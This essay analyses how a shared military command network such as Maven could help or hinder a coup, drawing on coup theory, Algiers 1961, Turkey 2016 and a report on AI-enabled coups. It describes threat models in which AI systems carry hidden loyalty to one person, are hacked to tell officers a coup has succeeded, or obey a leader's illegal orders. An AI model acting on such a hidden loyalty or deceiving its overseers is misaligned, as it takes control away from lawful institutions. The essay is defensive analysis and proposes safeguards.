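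Training may reduce the bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew more. Owen Daniels, an analyst at CSET, told Military Times that service members need to recognize when not to defer to a machine, and that the staffing shortage would make it harder to teach them.

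None of these experiments tested officers with real targets and the threat of a court-martial, so the percentages don't carry over directly to Maven. But the experiments do cast doubt on one popular remedy, having a reviewer decide before seeing the machine's answer. Holbrook's participants did that and still changed their minds. A better remedy would probably be to give some targets to a second reviewer who never sees the machine's answer, and have someone investigate the disagreements.

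### Does Maven inform or command?

The former senior defense official who distinguished platforms for information from platforms for command also described how Maven might become the second kind. The military could start "doing targeting off of it, rather than just coming up with targets" for humans to review, the official told DefenseScoop, adding, "That's a big deal." The Pentagon had not announced such a change. But Feinberg wrote in his memo that making Maven a program of record will help give commanders the command and control "necessary to fight and win wars", which suggests that he wants it to do more than display information.

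By one test, software is commanding rather than only informing people if a strike goes ahead when everyone at headquarters does nothing. The same platform can do both. It might wait for an officer's approval before sending a mission to a howitzer, but let a counter-drone battery fire unless its operator intervenes.

Recommendations can also become decisions in practice without any change to the software. If an officer approves 300 recommendations in a row, each within ten seconds, he still has the right to refuse, and on paper Maven is still advising him. But anyone who controls the recommendations effectively controls his decisions. A general could test whether this has happened at his headquarters by slipping a few obviously bad targets into an exercise and counting how many his officers approve.

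### Fuel, ammunition and crews

Even if all this is true, capturing the network might not mean capturing an army, because software can't refuel a tank. An M1 Abrams can drive about 265 miles on the roughly 500 gallons of fuel it holds. A HIMARS carries six guided rockets in one pod, and after firing them it needs a truck to bring another pod and soldiers to load it. Aircraft need mechanics, runways and spare parts. Whoever captured the network would need people at particular bases to keep doing this work, and those people might not want to.

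Keeping forces supplied through a long campaign is difficult even for the lawful US government. Harper reports that Stanley, after citing the 13,000 targets, asked whether the supply chains could support that kind of fighting for months or years, and called it a challenge. Someone who captured the network would have to keep the same supplies moving without a whole government's support, while mechanics stayed home and drivers followed the news on their phones.

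This is a strong reason to doubt that a captor could use the network to fight a long war or occupy a country, but a weaker reason to doubt that he could use it for a short seizure of power. A loaded launcher can fire six rockets without another delivery, and a fueled drone can take off once. Suppose a captor sends a false mission to ten batteries, and each has an independent 70 percent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is only about 3 percent, but the chance that at least one does is more than 99.99 percent. If he needs only one strike on a rival's headquarters, he'll almost certainly get it, unless the batteries warn one another first.

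Someone who captures the network may not need to fire a weapon. Two loyal brigades might be stationed near the capital, for example, while a battalion of 600 supports the coup. The battalion can't defeat the brigades, but it might not have to if one brigade receives a false order to stay in barracks because of a chemical leak and the other's fuel trucks go to the wrong town. Misleading the brigades takes no extra fuel or rockets.

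The physical limits help the brigades less here, because they can obey the false order by doing nothing. To respond, they would have to work out that the order was false, find fuel and move before the battalion finished. Officers with telephones might manage it in a few hours, and those who had practiced working without the network would be faster.

Controls on ammunition are a better obstacle. In peacetime, American units generally keep most of their live ammunition in guarded storage, and separate staff issue it against signed requests. A storekeeper who gets an unexpected request for rocket pods may well phone someone he knows before issuing them. If the Army connects the depot to the same software that approves strikes, he may see a request that the network has already marked as valid, and he'll have less reason to call.

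## Seizing command in past coups and what a fused network would change

A coup is an illegal seizure of government by people who already hold power inside the state, often in its armed forces. It may need very few troops. According to Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. The rest of each army could have crushed the plotters but stood aside. Someone who captured a battle network would also need most of the army to stand aside, because he couldn't fuel and reload its weapons alone.

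### Why armies stand aside

The strategist Edward Luttwak thinks plotters win by paralyzing everyone who might stop them. His practical handbook, *Coup d'État* (2016), was first published in 1968, and Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, credits it with influencing nearly everyone's thinking about coups. In Luttwak's account, plotters recruit people in a small but important part of the state. On the night of the coup, they arrest the leaders who could organize resistance, seize the broadcasting station and block the roads into the capital. Officials elsewhere will probably carry on working because they are used to obeying whoever is at the top. The plotters have to be quick, because they are most exposed between appearing and being obeyed, and because resistance in one place can encourage resistance in another.

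Luttwak expected coups to work best in poor countries with centralized governments, where few people take part in politics, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Coup d'Etat by Edward Luttwak*. The United States doesn't fit that description, though common command software would centralize one important part of its government. Luttwak's revised edition also considers coups in stable democracies after long economic distress.

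Naunihal Singh, a political scientist, puts more weight on what officers believe. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that an officer who hears of a coup usually can't tell who is winning, and that picking the wrong side is very dangerous. Each officer tries to guess what the others will do. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts it with the idea that coups are battles, won by the stronger side, or elections, won by the more popular side.

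Suppose a colonel prefers the present government. Being on its side if it survives is worth 3 to him, being on the plotters' side if they win is worth 1, and being on the losing side is worth −4. If p is the chance that the coup succeeds, backing it is worth p − 4(1 − p) and opposing it is worth 3(1 − p) − 4p. Backing it becomes the better choice once p is above 7/12, or about 58 percent. The plotters can therefore win his support without changing his politics if they convince him that the coup will probably succeed, and it will succeed if enough colonels believe that.

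Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000. He found that success was strongly correlated with the plotters' ability to appear in control and certain to win. Causation could partly run the other way, since plotters who already have strong support can more easily seize a radio station and sound confident. The interviews help with that problem, though participants explaining their choices years later may prefer to say they had been outnumbered.

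Singh also studied ten coups in Ghana and distinguishes those led by top officers, middle-ranking officers and ordinary soldiers. Top officers have an advantage because they can call meetings. In Daniel Filan's AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a tactic from Singh's book. Someone gathers the senior commanders, announces that everybody present supports the coup, and waits. If nobody dares to object, each leaves thinking the others agreed.

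### What a plotter would want from the network

A plotter who followed Luttwak would add a battle network to his list of key points to seize, and seizing it might make several of the others unnecessary. With an administrator's account, he might cut a loyal brigade off from its orders, its fuel deliveries and its map. If he couldn't capture the network, shutting it down would be nearly as useful, provided his own people could still talk by phone.

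A plotter who followed Singh would be more reluctant to shut the network down. An officer with a blank screen learns nothing about who is winning, and he'll start calling people. A working network would let the plotter reach every headquarters in the usual format, and each officer would know that the others had received the same message. The plotter might not need to send a message if the map showed 11 of 15 battalions moving in support of a new government, because undecided commanders could conclude from it that the coup was succeeding. He'd be unwise to show all 15, because any commander whose own battalion hadn't moved would know that the map was wrong. Davidson likewise says that radio proclamations work better when they don't exaggerate much.

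### Algiers, April 1961

By 1961 France had been fighting Algerian nationalists for more than six years, and President Charles de Gaulle was moving toward independence for the colony. Four retired generals who wanted to keep Algeria French began a coup on the night of April 21. Their paratroopers took Algiers, arrested the government's representative and seized the radio station. One of the four, Maurice Challe, had commanded the French forces in Algeria until the previous year, so many of the officers he called on knew him.

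This was a good start by Luttwak's standards, but seizing the radio station no longer gave the plotters control over what soldiers heard. Many conscripts owned transistor radios, cheap battery-powered sets that could pick up stations outside Algeria. The generals and de Gaulle both used radio to speak directly to soldiers, according to *Le transistor pendant la guerre d’Algérie*. On Sunday, April 23, de Gaulle forbade all French people, and above all soldiers, to carry out the generals' orders.

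People copied de Gaulle's speech onto leaflets and spread them across the colony, the Global Nonviolent Action Database reports. Most loyal conscripts stayed in their barracks and ignored the plotters. Pilots flew more than half of the transport and fighter planes out of Algeria so that the plotters couldn't use them to invade France, and other pilots faked mechanical faults. On Monday, ten million workers in France joined a one-hour strike. Many generals openly backed neither side. Mitsuishi, in *De Gaulle's 'victoire du transistor' of 1961 against Generals' Putsch*, writes that the putsch was over by April 26 and credits the radios and passive resistance.

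The generals could send orders through the army, but that gave them little control over conscripts who had heard a contrary order from the president. Because the president's order was broadcast, each conscript also knew that everyone else had heard it. A soldier who stayed in his bunk on Monday had good reason to think that thousands of others were doing the same. This fits Singh's account well.

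The radio may still get too much credit. Conscripts who wanted to go home had their own reasons to ignore a putsch that would have prolonged the war, and nobody can say what they would have done without de Gaulle's speech. The story that his speech ended the mutiny also suited de Gaulle. Small Wars Journal argues that he and his supporters belittled the rebel officers and presented their defeat as a test that the new French republic had passed.

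A captured network would have helped the generals leading the coup more against the pilots than against the conscripts. They might have marked the departing planes as hostile, or seen where each one landed. But an accurate map would have hurt them badly, because undecided generals could have watched half the transport planes leave.

### Turkey, July 2016

On the afternoon of July 15, 2016, Turkey's intelligence service warned the chief of the general staff, Gen. Hulusi Akar, of a plan to use three army helicopters that evening. In *Hulusi Akar Witness Statement* (2016), Akar says he told the military's operations center to keep aircraft grounded across Turkey. He also sent the head of the land forces to inspect the army aviation command under a pretext, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Three orders to prevent the coup attempt*.

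Akar had the authority to give the order and sent it through the proper channel, but the plotters flew anyway. Jets circled overhead that night, and warplanes carried out at least one airstrike in Ankara, according to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, cited in Fortune's *Turkey Clamps Down After Attempted Coup* (2016). A timeline from the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs puts the bombing of parliament at 2:42 a.m.

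The plotters began by raiding Akar's own headquarters. The heads of his private office and his deputy's were both in on the plot, and the plotters seized the two generals by force. They then sent three messages to units through MEDAS, the military's message and document system, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *The moment the coup attempt started to foil*, which draws on indictments and other documents:

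- At 9:28 p.m., "Appointments" gave people senior posts that others already held.
- At 9:53 p.m., "Participations" told units what to do in the coup.
- At 10:21 p.m., "Martial Law Directive" announced that a "Peace at Home Council" had taken power and ordered every unit to apply martial law at once.

Sending these messages from the General Staff made it look as if all the senior officers supported the coup, according to *Turkey's Failed Coup*. But the Institute for the Study of War (2016) found that most of the plotters were low- or middle-ranking officers, and that they had to detain Akar and others who refused to cooperate.

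Gen. Ümit Dündar, who commanded the First Army in Istanbul, noticed that something was wrong with the messages. Brig. Gen. Mehmet Partigöç had signed them and marked them "Thunderbolt", the highest urgency level, which officers associated with the chief of staff. Partigöç had no authority to use it after working hours. He had also signed as the council's chairman without giving a name or rank. Dündar tried to call Akar and his deputy but couldn't reach them. He told his forces not to obey the messages and put loyal units on alert.

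The plotters' own communications were much worse. Some of them used a WhatsApp group and were still exchanging phone numbers during the attempt, according to a Bellingcat analysis on the European Press Prize website. In Bellingcat's *Transcript of Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group* (2016), a major offers at 9:17 p.m. to pass updates to Ankara. A minute later, another asks people to stop answering every message because it is distracting.

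They also took the state broadcaster, where a presenter read out their statement, but left private stations on the air. Erdoğan, who had been on holiday, appeared on one of these stations, CNN Türk, by FaceTime and told people to resist. The government sent millions of text messages with the same appeal, according to The War Zone's *The Morning After Turkey's Smart Phone Coup*. The plotters surrendered within about 13 hours, Gursoy writes. The clashes killed at least 265 people.

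Parts of this account, which relies heavily on Akar and on prosecutors, are disputed. *Erdoğan’s coup crackdown remade Turkey*, published by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group of exiles, cites testimony about Akar's own role. The dispute is mainly over who planned the coup and who knew about it, and matters less for how the messages and broadcasts worked.

### What the plotters could have done with common software

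Control of MEDAS let the Turkish plotters send messages widely and caused about an hour of confusion. It didn't give them Akar's authority, and it couldn't stop Dündar from using a telephone or Erdoğan from going on television. A senior source told Hürriyet Daily News that, without Partigöç's mistakes of form, many units might have been deceived, at least at first. The claim is plausible, though the source was anonymous and had a motive to make the plot sound dangerous.

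Common software could have fixed those mistakes for the plotters by automatically filling in the sender's title and the message's urgency level. Good permission rules would have stopped Partigöç from sending such a message, but the plotters held Akar and his closest aides were helping them, so they might have sent it from his account.

The "Appointments" message would have been far more powerful in a network where a person's role determines what he can see and approve. In 2016 it was only a document, and an officer who received it could go on obeying his old commander. In such a network, an appointment could take effect as soon as an administrator entered it. Dündar might have lost his map and his right to issue orders at 9:28 p.m., almost an hour before the martial law message gave him a reason to be suspicious. He could still have phoned his subordinates, but their screens would have shown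 somebody else as their commander.

Erdoğan's reply would probably have worked anyway, because it went to the public through systems the army didn't run. Plotters could try to shut those systems down, but cutting mobile service, for example, would also cut off their own WhatsApp group. A president may find it harder today to prove that he is free. In 2016 a live video call was good evidence, but AI can now fake one convincingly, and either side could accuse the other of doing so.

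### Rival forces under separate command

Many rulers who fear a coup build a second armed force outside the regular army, such as a presidential guard or a militarized police. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Quinlivan describes how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria used such methods to protect their regimes. Turkey's police played a similar role in 2016, when their special operations units took the gendarmerie headquarters from pro-coup soldiers the morning after the coup attempt began.

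Counterbalancing does seem to make coup attempts less likely to succeed. De Bruin (2018) found this in *Preventing Coups d'état*, using data on state security forces across countries and over time, along with 16 case studies. The benefit is substantial, since nearly half of all attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*.

Counterbalancing also has large drawbacks. De Bruin found that it doesn't deter coup attempts and sometimes provokes them because regular soldiers resent the rival force (Hamilton College, *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*). It also makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that led to civil war. In *Trading coups for civil war*, Powell (2014) found that African states with more counterweights had a significantly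 higher risk of civil conflict. Dividing an army also makes it fight worse, according to Powell (2014) in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, because the divided forces struggle to work together and the rival force takes money from the regular one.

Powell and De Bruin differ on why dividing the armed forces helps prevent coups, and the difference matters a great deal when those forces share software. Powell emphasizes that divided forces have trouble coordinating, which makes a coup harder to organize. If that is the main reason, a network that lets every force share plans and orders could remove much of the protection just by working as designed.

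De Bruin found that motives mattered more than coordination problems. Soldiers in a separate force have a reason to resist a coup, perhaps because they expect the plotters to disband them. A presidential guard that shared software and a map with the army would still not want the army to win. On this view, the danger comes when somebody else controls the network the guard depends on, because then the plotters can stop the guard from seeing or moving, even if they can't make it join them.

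Suppose an army and a national police force both use one system for maps and orders, and army headquarters runs the accounts. If the army's leaders attempt a coup, they can lock the police out in the first minute. If the police share the map but keep their own accounts, their own radio network and a copy of the map software, the leaders can deceive them for a while but can't cut off their communications. A force meant to counterbalance the army therefore loses much less by sharing information with it than by sharing administrators.

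The United States doesn't counterbalance in the way Iraq or Syria did, though it has separate services, police forces that answer to cities and states, and National Guard units that normally answer to governors. Maven's spread to the National Guard Bureau doesn't by itself change who commands the Guard, but it would matter if governors' staff came to rely on an operating picture or user accounts that only federal officials could administer.

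Forces that have been joined are also hard to separate later. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from the puzzle that dictators split their forces despite a serious risk that the military will retaliate. A government that suddenly pulled its police off the army's network would show the generals that it distrusted them.

### What the AI-enabled coups report adds

Three researchers at Forethought consider a more drastic possibility, in which plotters barely need soldiers. Their report covers future AI that outperforms the best people at tasks such as hacking, strategy and weapons design, and it identifies three dangers. AI workers and machines could be openly loyal to one leader. They could be secretly loyal to someone, much like human spies. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI so capable that nobody else can compete.

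The researchers describe four ways to seize power with military AI:

- A leader gets designers to build machines that follow his orders even when the orders are illegal.
- Someone at an AI company hides a loyalty to himself in models that later design or run military systems.
- A group with far better hacking tools breaks into many military machines at once, disables some and uses the rest.
- A leader or company uses AI to design and manufacture a private force too quickly and secretly for anyone to stop it.

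All but the last depend on the armed forces having already deployed many autonomous machines. The researchers wrote in April 2025 that existing systems weren't autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup. Maven and NGC2 have spread since then, but neither replaces an army's crews with autonomous machines, so the report is mostly a warning about what the network could connect later.

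One of its scenarios doesn't need uncrewed weapons. Most military staff have come to use the same AI advice system because it is better than its competitors. A group of officers hacks it so that it advises everyone at the same moment that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. They then take the main government buildings and meet no serious opposition from the military. The AI system serves the same purpose as the radio station in Singh's account, but it reaches each officer privately. This scenario is much closer to something Maven's language models might do. Its weakness is that officers can talk to each other, and one would probably call a friend and learn that the coup had surprised him too.

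The report recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and make sure no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. An executive whose company's model was secretly loyal to him would then control only part of the force, and rival companies would have the expertise to inspect the model. But the report notes that contractors might all use the best company's AI to design their products, which could spread a hidden loyalty to all of them. Several suppliers also offer little protection against a president whom every system obeys.

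### Objections to the report and replies

Filan objected that a government with two-thirds of the military should defeat a plotter with one-third. Davidson agreed that it would, if the two-thirds all knew they were on the same side. If they aren't sure of one another, a plotter with a tenth of the forces might seize the main buildings, threaten key commanders and claim wide support, and the rest might never find out that there were enough of them to stop him.

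Filan also suggested that a coup would be harder if AI systems were as varied as people. Davidson replied that the plotter might need only 10 percent of them to be secretly loyal to him, as long as the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This is a good reply, and it poses a problem for designers. Doing nothing when orders conflict sounds cautious and is right if the danger is a machine killing the wrong people, but it may be wrong if forces loyal to the constitution have to stop a coup.

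A more basic objection is that coups have deep social causes. Belkin and Schofer (2003), in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, measure the risk by the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the regime and the country's history of coups. By those measures, an established democracy should be fairly safe whatever software its army uses. Davidson accepts that mature democracies have been robust against military coups. He and his colleagues think this is largely because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect each other to be, but a machine has that loyalty only if someone builds it in.

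This reply is convincing for an automated army, but the present network still has people at most of its important steps. Belkin and Schofer's factors probably still protect the United States well against a colonel with a stolen account, but they protect it less against someone already in office who can slowly weaken civil society and the courts before he needs the army.

Some readers of the report worried that leaders would use the fear of a coup as an excuse to put their own allies in charge of AI companies. The researchers want more government oversight, but they want it spread across the legislature, several parties and outside auditors. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, but argue that some are hard for a leader to remove alone, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity to seize power may never try.

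### When the captor is the lawful leader

Political scientists use the terms executive coup and self-coup for a president or prime minister illegally staying in power. The leader fills courts and ministries with loyalists and removes the checks on his power one at a time, often without a single decisive event. He doesn't need to arrest the chief of staff or steal a password. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He thinks democracies are much more vulnerable to executive coups than to military ones.

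The network's identity checks would only confirm that his orders are genuine, so the main obstacle is people who refuse to follow them. American soldiers must obey lawful orders, and they can't excuse an obvious crime by saying they were ordered to commit it. When an order is neither clearly lawful nor obviously criminal, military law presumes that it is lawful, so a soldier who refuses risks a court-martial if the judge disagrees with him.

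Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 people to carry it out, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. If software cuts the number to three, the chance falls to 27 percent. It may fall further, because a leader can choose three loyalists much more easily than 20.

A smaller group has some advantage, because its members can't as easily pass responsibility to someone else. A clerk among 2,000 can tell himself that somebody more senior must have checked the order, while each of three officers knows that the outcome depends on him. But some of the people who remain may know too little to refuse. A rocket crew that sees only coordinates can't object that the target is a political rival, so its legal duty to refuse, though unchanged, would be almost useless.

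Refusals also work because they are public. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third man in line fired the prosecutor that evening. The refusals delayed Nixon by only a few hours, but the uproar they caused helped to end his presidency. If a general declines a request on a screen and the software passes it to his deputy, the public may never hear that he refused. Some of the effect of a public refusal would survive if refused orders had to go to outside lawyers or to Congress before anyone else could approve them, but this would also slow down lawful orders.

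Replacing soldiers with machines could remove even these refusals. Davidson thinks it might be completely legal under current American law to program military robots to simply obey the commander in chief. Forethought would rather have the robots obey the law and sometimes refuse an order, but its researchers admit this is hard to specify. A robot that follows the letter of the law might accept a loophole that no soldier would take seriously, and one that defers to a committee on hard cases would give the committee the power to stage its own coup.

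### How the same network could stop a coup

Common software could make a coup harder to hide. If vehicles report their positions automatically, a battalion that leaves its barracks at nine in the evening without orders will show up on maps across the country. The plotters could switch off the vehicles' trackers, but 40 vehicles disappearing at once would also look strange. In Turkey, the government's warning came from its intelligence service only hours before the coup began, and Akar responded by sending a general to look around.

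A government could also respond much faster. Dündar worked out by himself that the orders were false, and other commanders had to hear it from him or from television. On a common network that the government still controlled, he could have warned every headquarters within a minute of the first message. By Singh's logic, the warning would also show undecided officers that a senior general was resisting and that all their colleagues knew it. If the plotters controlled some accounts and the government others, officers would receive contradictory orders that all looked valid, and they would probably go back to using telephones.

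The network would also leave evidence. Investigators in Turkey had the times and texts of the MEDAS messages and the plotters' WhatsApp chat. Officers who knew that a battle network's logs would identify them might be less willing to join a coup.

But plotters who win can also use a record of who did what to identify those who refused. In the earlier example, the colonel would back the coup if its chance of success was above 58 percent. If the records double his penalty for backing the loser from 4 to 8, whichever side loses, that threshold falls to 55 percent. His preference for the lawful government affects his choice less because he is more afraid of backing the loser. If the records double only the penalty for joining a failed coup, the threshold rises to 69 percent.

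A government that wanted the second result would have to keep the records where victorious plotters couldn't read them. It would also have to use them fairly afterward, because records that can expose a plot can also help the surviving leader decide whom to purge. By the day after the Turkish coup began, the authorities had detained at least 2,839 soldiers and removed 2,745 judges from duty. Erdoğan's government went on to use emergency powers for mass dismissals and to complete the move to an executive presidency.
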